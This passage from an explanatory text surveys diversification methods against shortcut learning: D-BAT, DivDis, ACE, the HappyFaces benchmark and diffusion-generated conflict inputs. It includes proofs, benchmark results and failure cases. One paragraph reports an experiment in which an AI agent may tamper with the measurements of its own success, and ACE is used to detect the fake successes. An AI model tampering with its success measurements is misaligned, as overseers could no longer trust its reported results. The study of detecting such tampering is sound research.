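Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate networks one after another. The first network trains normally and will probably learn the simplest feature. The second learns the same training labels, but a penalty discourages it from agreeing with the first on the unlabelled pool. If the networks give an unlabelled input x probabilities p₁ and p₂ of having label 1, the penalty is

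A(x) = −ln[ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks would choose different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. The second network minimises its training loss plus α times the penalty.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers two perfectly confounded features. In terms of the photographs, it assumes that the training labels are clean, that the first network uses only one feature, and that the pool contains only conflict inputs, with both kinds equally common. Under these assumptions, the second network will use only the other feature.

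The proof is short. Suppose the first network uses the text. It outputs 0 for a smiling face marked SAD and 1 for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. Let a and b be the second network's outputs for these two photographs. The average penalty is

½[−ln a − ln(1 − b)],

which is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0. These are the outputs of a network that uses expression. The training labels fix its outputs on the other two kinds of photograph, so the second network behaves like f_c would with clean labels.

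If the pool instead contains equal numbers of all four kinds, the penalty also pushes the second network to disagree about ordinary photographs, where the first network is right. For a smiling face marked HAPPY, the training loss is lowest at an output of 1 and the penalty is lowest at 0. When each is weighted by how often the photograph occurs, the output that minimises their sum is 2/(2 + α). With α = 1, the second network would give a 67% probability to a label that is always correct, so the penalty would damage its calibration on the training distribution. With α = 0.01, the output would be 99.5%. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to one millionth, with smaller values when the pool resembled the training data.

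The D-BAT experiments used three datasets in which a shortcut was completely correlated with the intended feature. In the first, each handwritten digit had its own colour, and the intended feature was the digit's shape. The other two stacked a digit, always 0 or 1, above a picture of clothing in one dataset and of a vehicle in the other, and the intended feature was the lower picture. Some experiments drew the unlabelled pool from the test distribution, where the shortcut was random. Others used a pool that contained none of the categories the network had to classify. In the vehicle dataset, for example, the lower pictures in this pool showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

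| Dataset | Standard, matching pool | D-BAT, matching pool | Standard, different pool | D-BAT, different pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

The first row uses ten digits with the matching pool and five with the different pool, so guessing would score 10% and 20%. D-BAT performed well with a different pool on the first two datasets but lost most of its advantage on the vehicles. The D-BAT figures are for the better of the two networks. The researchers chose it using labelled validation images with a random shortcut, so they had labelled conflict inputs to guide the choice.

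### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman work, turned the photographs of faces into a public test called HappyFaces in 2022. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes three sets of images. In the labelled set, expression and text always agree. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, and the validation set contains them in equal numbers. A method must use the labelled and unlabelled sets to produce one classifier for expression and one for text, without being told which combination any unlabelled image shows. A person can then label one ambiguous image. According to the post, that label also shows which of the two classifiers the person wants.

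The mix rate is the percentage of unlabelled images that are conflict inputs. A lower mix rate makes the task harder. The benchmark has two scores: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and the average accuracy for mix rates from 0% to 30%. Two classifiers that both read the text would average 75%, since they would be right about every word and half of the expressions, so only accuracy above 75% counts as progress. When the post appeared, the best results were 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 90.3%. At a mix rate of 0%, the unlabelled images contain no evidence that there are two features, so a method would need a helpful bias to succeed.

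One reader objected in the comments that the task is closer to clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled set, and give the other two groups opposite labels in both possible ways. This would produce the two classifiers, but only if the program grouped the images by expression and text rather than, say, age or lighting.

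Another reader asked what would stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier received only the face and the other only the words. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the two features are. The first commenter added that a customer buying a safety system would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI answered that the benchmark is a toy model of a tool for monitoring classifiers after engineers with that knowledge have built them.

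A third comment suggested removing the conflict inputs from Waterbirds to get an equally hard but more natural test. Waterbirds-CC is such a dataset.

### Dependence on the mix rate

DivDis and D-BAT make different assumptions about the pool. Pagliardini and colleagues gave an example against minimising mutual information, in which every unlabelled point is a conflict input. The two single-feature classifiers then give opposite answers on the whole pool, so their mutual information is as high as possible, and minimising it leads to a diagonal boundary that mixes the features. Penalising agreement instead leads to the correct boundary.

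In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed that either method can beat the other, depending on the mix rate. For linear classifiers in two dimensions, they proved that D-BAT finds the intended boundary at a mix rate of 100%, and a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one at a time finds it at 50%. At 100%, the DivDis boundary stops halfway between the two features, and at 50%, the D-BAT boundary rotates past the intended one. On images combining digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from a method's best value. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods did no better than chance.

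The mutual information for the photographs shows why DivDis performs poorly at low mix rates. With a mix rate of 10% and half the faces smiling, a correct expression head and a correct text head have mutual information of about 0.37. Two heads that disagreed on half the pool could have zero mutual information, but four-fifths of their disagreements would be on photographs where expression and text agree.

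Aligned AI's own method, described in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem by having the user set a minimum mix rate, the smallest share of inputs on which the features are assumed to conflict. Suppose the pool has 1,000 photographs and the minimum is 10%. The program finds the 50 photographs on which the first head is most likely to output 0 and the second 1, and the 50 on which the reverse is most likely. It trains the heads to be more confident in those disagreements and does not train them to disagree on the other 900. It repeats the selection as the heads change. If the true mix rate is at least 10%, with enough conflict inputs of each kind, a correct pair of heads incurs no penalty. If it is only 5%, the program has to train the heads to disagree on at least 50 photographs where the features agree.

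Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six completely correlated datasets with mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was the best at 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as in the independent tests by Benoit and colleagues. ACE users therefore need a good estimate of the mix rate. One way to get it is to try several minimums and take the highest that does not greatly increase held-out loss. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on more realistic ones, but the researchers knew the true mix rates when they chose the loss cutoff.

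The researchers also tried ACE on a task in which an AI agent may tamper with the measurements of its own success. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the real outcome, so the two are perfectly confounded. In the untrusted examples, about 10% of apparent successes are fake. The researchers knew that the agent never tampers when the outcome is actually good, so any conflict must be a bad outcome that looks good, and they could identify the intended head without a label. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one of two datasets and fell further behind it on the other.

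### A pool without conflict inputs

The lowest nonzero mix rate in these comparisons was 10%. Real pools may have far fewer conflict inputs, or none if they come from the training distribution.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, generate conflict inputs instead of collecting them. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, on images whose features are perfectly confounded. Partway through training, the model produces some combinations absent from its training data, such as a heart in a new colour. With more training, it matches the training distribution more closely, and the new combinations become rare. The method therefore depends on stopping training at the right time and on the model's errors being useful.

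The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images. For simple shapes, this raised the number of networks that used a feature other than colour from 0 to between 4 and 11, depending on how the researchers measured disagreement. For photographs of faces where ethnicity was the shortcut, between 2 and 23 networks used another feature. Using real conflict inputs instead worked somewhat better, with 1 to 16 networks for the shapes and 6 to 38 for the faces. In every case most networks still used the shortcut, and average accuracy on the original task usually fell, although a single network is enough if a team can select the right one afterwards.

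### Disagreement for irrelevant reasons

Even a pool full of conflict inputs does not guarantee that any classifier will learn the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues prove that many classifiers can all disagree with one another on at least half of the pool while none labels more than half of it correctly. The smallest case has two inputs and three classifiers. For example, the inputs could be a smiling face marked SAD and an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, with labels that follow expression. Three of the rules in the earlier table are "the text is HAPPY", "either is true" and "both are true". Any two of them disagree on at least one of the photographs, and none gets more than one right.

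A network's design and earlier training influence which rules it finds. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best pretrained network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and that using up to five classifiers instead of two did not recover the loss. The best design also depended on the pool. With D-BAT and the same training data, a simple network scored 89% and a more complex one 57% on one pool, while on another they scored 55% and 77%. Each network did better on the pool where the intended rule always conflicted with the rule it learned first.

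Classifiers can also disagree because the pool differs from the training data in a way unrelated to the task. Pagliardini et al. and Daniels et al. both acknowledge this problem. Suppose all the training photographs were taken by day and half of the pool was taken at night. One head predicts from the text, and another does the same by day but reverses its prediction at night. Both fit every training label, and they disagree on half of the pool. If the time of day is unrelated to the text, the mutual information between their predictions on the pool is zero, so DivDis does not favor a head that uses expression over the second head.

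Labelling a random sample from the pool would show the team that it should keep neither head, but would not give it a better one. If all four kinds of photograph were equally common by day and at night, and labels followed expression, each head would be right about half the time on the sample. The team would then have to train new heads or work out for itself what the second feature was.
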